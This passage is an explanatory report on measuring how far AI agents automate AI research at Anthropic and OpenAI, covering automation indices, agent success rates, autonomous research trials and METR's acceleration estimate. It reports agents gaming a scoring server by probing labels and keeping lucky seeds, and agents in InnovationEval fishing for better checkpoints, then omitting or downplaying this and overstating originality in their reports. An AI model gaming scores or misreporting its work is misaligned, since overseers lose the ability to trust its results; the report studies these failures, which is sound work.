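The index may overstate AI's share of the work because it relies on written records. An agent leaves a detailed log of everything it does, while two researchers who decide over lunch to drop an idea may leave no record. AI also contributes least to decisions of this kind, so a sample of written records could easily miss some of the least automated work.

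Another problem is that Claude is used to rate how much of the work Claude did. Some judges in Pombal and colleagues' tests scored their own answers too highly, and a Claude rater might similarly overstate Claude's share. That bias may not carry over, since deciding who did the work is a different task from grading an answer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

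Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to Mint, plans to publish it regularly. A series of values measured the same way would be better evidence of change than any single value is of the true level. To keep the values comparable, Anthropic would have to use the same version of Claude as the rater each time, or have the old and new versions rate the same tasks whenever it switches.

### How long the agents run

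OpenAI's best-known measure is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, and explains that the count includes subagents, which other agents launch. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the hours people worked.

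Agent use rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level in two months, by an estimate that assumes researchers work five days out of seven. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which includes weekends. That comes to 8.0 per human workday, the unit used for the earlier figure. Without this conversion, the increase would appear to be about 80%.

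The same conversion raises the May figure from 0.5 to 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still worked more hours than agents before June. The conversion is approximate because researchers take holidays and sometimes work at weekends, and because OpenAI's data cover most but not all of its agent use.

Much of this time comes from agents running in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

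An agent that fails after six hours adds more hours to OpenAI's total than one that succeeds in two, and a faster model could do the same work while lowering the total. Other measures of volume have similar problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that "output" for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. In context, "output" must mean what the agents produce, since nobody at OpenAI claims that its researchers make 124 times as many discoveries.

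Companies may also count agents differently. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If all of them ran around the clock, they would produce 90,000 agent-workdays a day. It would take almost 16,000 researchers to use that many at OpenAI's October rate, twice the total staff OpenAI planned to have by the end of the year. Anthropic's count covers engineering as well as research, and its staff may use agents more heavily. But without a common definition of a working agent, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from different ways of counting.

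### Which tasks agents finish on their own

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI calculates them by having an agent review its researchers' sessions and judge whether the coding agent did what the researcher asked. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers got a usable result more often than this, because they could step in when an agent went wrong.

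In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require the system to work alone or to succeed most of the time, so an agent that fails to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on its own can still meet it.

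OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the reported success rate a good deal. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 65%. The clear successes may include mistakes too, as TechRadar reports that tasks which appear finished can contain errors that take people a lot of work to correct.

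The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Agents succeeded on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

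It is surprising that agents do not do best at code, because a program can test code much more easily than it can judge a report or an analysis. One explanation is that the coding tasks are longer and involve large systems in which a small mistake breaks something else. Another is that grading is less strict when work is harder to check, so a fluent summary with a wrong conclusion may pass. Both may be true. The second is worth taking seriously because, in the trial described earlier, the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' findings.

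Changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise in success. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68%. Grouping tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the mix can also change among tasks of the same length. The number of tokens that OpenAI's agents used for monitoring runs rose notably between January and August. This doesn't prove that the mix of tasks shifted in this way, but the company warns that such changes may explain part of the improvement.

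The success rates could instead understate how much the models have improved. OpenAI's staff report that they now give agents longer and higher-level tasks than before, and they may also choose harder tasks within each length group.

The rates also leave out tasks that researchers don't delegate. If researchers gave agents only half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed 23% of such tasks on their own. Researchers seem to keep high-level planning for themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research, and planning remained a minimal part of it from January to August, even though output grew in every phase. But a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this measure would understate how much planning agents do.

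Anthropic's agents succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May, while OpenAI's succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks five months later. Both companies count a task as a success only if it needs no correction from a person. The gap is poor evidence that Anthropic's agents are twice as good, because open-ended tasks are not necessarily long and each company used its own judge, tasks and models.

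### Who had the ideas

For its November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. The pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they named, though AI models had helped to implement those ideas.

Their answers changed for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, researchers who worked on post-training (the training that follows pre-training) and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

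Such accounts depend on memory and on what people count as an idea. The second researcher could reasonably have credited himself, Codex or both. Researchers also have professional reasons to see the ideas that worked as their own, and may forget that an agent's summary of earlier papers set them thinking. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and credit Codex with an insight that it only put into clearer words.

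Even so, a change between two models released about two months apart deserves attention, especially because it appears in pre-training but not in the other two areas. If researchers had just become more willing to credit AI, the change should have appeared in all three. But a few conversations about two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention. Some complain that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", poor work that people must review closely before they use it on a larger scale. One pre-training researcher agreed that his judgement was better but had no confidence that this would last long.

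### What outsiders could check

Both companies measure themselves and choose what to publish. A company that sells coding agents benefits from high figures, and OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, a business essay about what customers can gain from better models, repeats the 3.1 agent-workdays figure as an example from its own staff. Low figures can also help a company reassure the public that people are still in charge.

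OpenAI disclosed that agents working alone fail at three-quarters of serving-code tasks, and Anthropic warned readers not to take its eightfold increase in code at face value. These disclosures make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but the companies' methods could still be flawed.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organizations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the R&D Automation Index, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. To check the index, people could rate 200 randomly chosen tasks from the original 15,000, which would take 100 hours at half an hour per task. If they put 26% of the tasks at AL4, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points in either direction. That would be enough to show that the true share was not 10%, but not enough to distinguish 26% from 22%. The raters would first have to agree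 on what counts as AL4, and Epoch AI's own researchers found their ratings subjective.

OpenAI's success rates would need a different check. Evaluators could reread a sample of sessions the classifier marked as successful, ask the researchers whether they used the result, and look for errors found later. They could also check how many sessions the company excluded.

Evaluators with access to a laboratory can't always publish what they see. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, according to Infobae. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its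 main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the redactions include an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view. Still, METR has shown it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

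Credit for ideas would be hardest to verify, but conversations with Codex leave a record. An evaluator could look up who first proposed the modification that made one idea in GPT-6.2 Astra work. The evaluator could also count how many of Codex's other suggestions the researcher had turned down, but couldn't tell from the record how many of those would have worked.

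## Can AI agents carry out a research project without people?

OpenAI's success rates are for tasks that a researcher picked, explained and could take back at any time. A whole project also involves thinking of approaches, dropping the bad ones, deciding which results to believe and noticing when the evidence answers the question. In four tests from 2026, agents had to do most or all of this themselves. They did best when people had already chosen the problem and an automatic way to score the results, and worst when given only a research question.

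### A weak teacher for a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on an AI safety problem at Anthropic, which published the results in April 2026. AI safety researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. To study this, they have a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, and the problem is to train the stronger model well despite them.

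The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (a − w) / (c − w)

Here *a* is the strong model's accuracy with the method, *w* is the weak model's accuracy, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

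Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000 in computing and model use. At the $165 an hour assumed earlier, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $18,500, so the agents got a much better result for similar money. But the people had kept to published methods, while the agents could invent their own and build on the people's code.

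One agent's method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model groups similar texts. This method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", recovered 75% of the gap. But people had given each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents mostly pursued the same few ideas and made slower progress.

The agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and some found ways to cheat. They could change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They also trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

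The 97% therefore comes from a test that the agents could practise on, so results on other datasets are a better guide. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's own judgements.

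### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. People chose the behaviours and three to five benchmarks for each.

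Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A program then calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark. It combined the figures with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark score did not improve. Another Claude model read the code beforehand and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

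According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Their leading methods improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods probably also weakened instruction-following. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

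For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20%. It also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

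Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between agents and people, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents tried around 150 methods for each behaviour, and picking the best of so many noisy scores makes the chosen method look better than it is. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. A researcher who could run a half-hour test might have spotted and fixed the problem.

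The study does show that trial and error has become cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. The researchers received $150 an hour, so a day's work on one idea cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But all the agents had already read a survey of work by people. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from those of its own answers that weren't flattering.

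In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten behaviours in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It could create training data but not invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment was much closer to a laboratory's real work, but the 65% was measured on the same automated audit that the agents had spent those 60 hours optimising for. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

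### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also gives agents a score to improve, but they have to find a new method that is as good as one from a recent paper. Owen and Bye published early results in October 2026. The paper they chose introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

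Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $6,000 at $2 an hour. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods the model already knew.

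Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best results. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out entirely. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were, and Owen and Bye had to check every result.

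The agents were short of ideas, but they also struggled to make a good idea work when they had one. The newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, which its report did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 did not match it even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

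The comparison sets a high bar for the agents, because SDPO was chosen after it had succeeded, and many projects by capable people produce nothing as good. Owen and Bye do not report how a human team would do from the same starting point with 3,000 GPU-hours. They tested only one innovation. They think recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two research questions and six days

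In the trial described earlier, from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers and had no score to improve. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle.

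For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas | Data for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
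| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and repaired it. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites.

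The agents' judgement was much weaker. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but tested them on small, made-up or hand-picked datasets. Failure on such data is weak evidence against an idea, yet the agents dropped ideas because of it. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they ended up with their weakest. The agent working on the second paper tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

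The agents could have afforded to do more, since they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

The agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. It isn't clear how well the reviewing agent could judge a paper, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

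Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. Both agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This differs from the InnovationEval results, possibly because the agents in this study had no score that a lucky run could raise, although the models and instructions were also different.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the test shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not whether a person would have done better in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and say they sought collaborators who do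 not all share it. The team also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Choosing the next step

Dropping an idea too early and sticking with a bad one are both poor choices about what to do next. In Anthropic's test of such choices, described earlier, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the person's 64% of the time when the person had chosen badly, but models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time when the person had chosen well.

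By these two figures, a laboratory that always followed the model would choose better than its researchers at a share 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all decisions, where *q* is the share at which the researchers go wrong. This exceeds 50% only if the researchers are wrong at more than 68% of their decisions. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers take detours, but it is presumably much less than that.

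A researcher who asks a model for a second opinion can use its good suggestions and ignore the bad ones. When an agent works alone, nobody filters out its bad ideas, and its mistakes add up. If it makes a sound choice 90% of the time and a project depends on 20 choices in a row, it has a 12% chance of getting them all right. In real projects a researcher can go back and change a bad choice, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test rarely did so after the first ten hours.

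### Does incremental research need taste?

Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, pointing out that great ideas like the Transformer come years apart. If so, agents could do most AI research without much research taste.

The best evidence that they can comes from tasks where small changes add up. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a test run by the AI company Prime Intellect, ranks agents on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record needs 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Prime Intellect says the winning changes are improvements to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Claude's 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's training-code test is a similar success.

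Yet Fable 5 made no progress in InnovationEval, which also had a numerical score, so an automatic score can't be the only thing that separates success from failure. In the speedrun, an agent can improve a known method bit by bit and see each gain. SDPO is a different way of training, and an agent building it may see worse results until all the parts work together. Fable 5.1 gave up at about this point.

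SDPO is an ordinary advance by the standards of published research, not a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer. If Anthropic's "incremental" progress includes methods like this, agents can't yet reliably produce it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at frontier laboratories is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up the second kind, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress.

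Wen and colleagues also object that a large variety of attempts may substitute for taste. Their agents progressed faster when they started from different directions, but Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of their own agents' ideas and the results. Trials in both studies also took little compute. In the August study, 150 half-hour trials took 75 GPU-hours. If each trial took 100 GPU-hours, 150 of them would use 15,000, five times InnovationEval's budget, and an agent would have to choose its trials more carefully.

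Small steps also need some taste. In the two harder tests, agents misjudged which results to trust and when to drop an approach. A researcher who adjusts one setting at a time still has to tell a real gain from a lucky run. When a task has a reliable score, another run or a fresh dataset can expose such mistakes. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research has no clear test of success. They argue that agents doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of whether a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

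## Does automating research speed up AI progress?

Agents can speed up research without finishing a project alone, because researchers can hand them the parts they do well. But a gain in researchers' productivity doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. People may misjudge their own productivity, and much of any real gain in individual productivity doesn't translate into faster model improvement.

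### How much faster people work

Anthropic asked 130 of its staff how many times more they produce with AI than without it, and the median answer was about four. To answer, people have to imagine doing the same work without AI, and a 2025 METR trial suggests that they are bad at this.

METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when the real figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. With an error of that size, a reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error, since they do different work with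 much better tools.

The finding that AI slows developers down is probably out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which developers from the first trial saved an estimated 18% of their time with AI, and new recruits saved 4%. Both margins of error include zero. METR believes the true gains were larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helps most with those. Randomised trials need developers who are willing to work without AI some of the time, and such developers are becoming hard to find.

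Laboratories therefore rely on surveys, which can be weak evidence even when people answer honestly. METR criticised the sample size, framing and question granularity of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey was part of the non-public evidence behind the report, so readers saw only a summary of the results.

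The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

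### From a faster researcher to a better model

Suppose a project takes ten days, of which a researcher works for six and waits four for training runs. If AI makes her work four times as fast, her part takes a day and a half and the whole project takes 5.5 days. She finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. She could start another project while she waits, but if the laboratory's chips are already busy, her extra experiments would take chips from someone else's.

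Better algorithms are also only one reason models improve. Suppose half of a laboratory's usual yearly progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs. If algorithmic progress becomes 1.8 times as fast and training runs keep growing at the same rate, overall progress becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the researcher worked 12 times as fast, her projects would move 2.2 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast.

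The calculation assumes that each finished project is as valuable as before, but later projects may be less valuable because researchers usually do the most promising ones first and improvements tend to become harder to find.

For similar reasons, METR thought it would be surprising if Anthropic's overall progress clearly accelerated. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on larger training runs, so other inputs to research would have to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

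### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tested these expectations from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

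The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's general capability. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
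| AECI with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at its earlier pace. The confidence interval covers random variation within one way of analysing the scores. The wider range in the second row shows how much the result also depends on choices the analysts could reasonably have made differently.

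According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the assessment thought that progress on such tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were less sure about broader and vaguer tasks. The AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check, so it could rise faster than the models' general usefulness. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months.

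### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A laboratory can also improve its models faster by using more compute to train them. But this explains an acceleration only if training compute grew faster than before. If it tripled every year both before and during the acceleration, it would contribute about the same amount to progress in each period. Anthropic gave METR figures for the compute used in each kind of training, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Readers cannot repeat the comparison because they don't have those figures.

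By elimination, most of the speedup should come from better research or a larger research effort. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% refers only to the increase in the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 and other causes 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes current progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. This ignores any help that AI already gave before October 2025.

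Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without people. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic's redactions make the 80% especially hard to judge, and they leave outsiders knowing much more about the size of the speedup than about its cause. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speedup are also commercially sensitive.

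### Anthropic's lower estimates

Anthropic itself had published lower figures. In August, it reported that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one of the indicators in the private report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

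The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gives readers the impression of a clear gap, although 1.97 and 2 are effectively the same measurement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The exact figure matters more when a company ties its safety policy to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"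 appears to have been crossed.

Some of Anthropic's other estimates were lower because they left out its newest models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its technical report, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

### A faster pace or a single jump

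Anthropic's scores are also consistent with its models making one large jump in early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose models usually gain 15 points a year, and one year a single discovery adds another 6. Progress that year is 1.4 times the usual amount, but the next year it returns to 15 points.

thezvi considers this a reasonable reading of the public models alone, but not once the internal ones are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and came to a similar conclusion. A jump at Mythos does not fit the scores by itself, but a jump followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before fits them well. On that reading, progress has sped up, though by less than a single straight line since October 2025 suggests.

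dprkay also notes that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and guesses that they are different versions of the same pre-trained models. If so, they add less evidence than separately trained models would.

Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview is another reason for caution. After interviewing staff, the company said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). This supports METR's view that other causes mattered more at the beginning, but it is weaker evidence about the following months, when researchers could use Mythos Preview itself.

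Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could make another discovery of this size at any time, and on a graph it would look much like the effect of automation.

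Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read newer models' results on real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. Flat results are good evidence against sudden, runaway improvement, but a laboratory can still progress twice as fast if its models help with many small jobs. He also wrote before METR published its figures. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon is a closer comparison. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration, so Anthropic's experience may not apply to the whole industry.

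### When progress would keep speeding up by itself

METR's figures can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration would continue without more staff or training compute, because the company's inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strongly one improvement in AI speeds up the next.

They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If having 1% more researchers leads to 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

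In their basic model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. When *A* doubles, a laboratory needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. *C* is the capability of its models, and *Ȧ* is the amount by which *A* rises in a year. Better algorithms affect *Ȧ* in two ways. They make further improvements harder or easier to find, and they produce more capable models that help with the search. Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*, progress in algorithms is self-sustaining if

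ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage, so if efficiency doubles and the yearly improvement also doubles, the growth rate stays the same. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E − 1), where *E* is the left-hand side of the condition. If the direct effect, ε(Ȧ, A), is 0.2 and the effect through better models is 0.5, then *E* is 0.7 and the growth rate falls by 19% with each doubling. If the effect through better models were 1.0, *E* would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise by 15% with each doubling.

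In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find the effect too small to produce a self-sustaining acceleration by itself, so such an acceleration in AI would depend on the help that models give to research.

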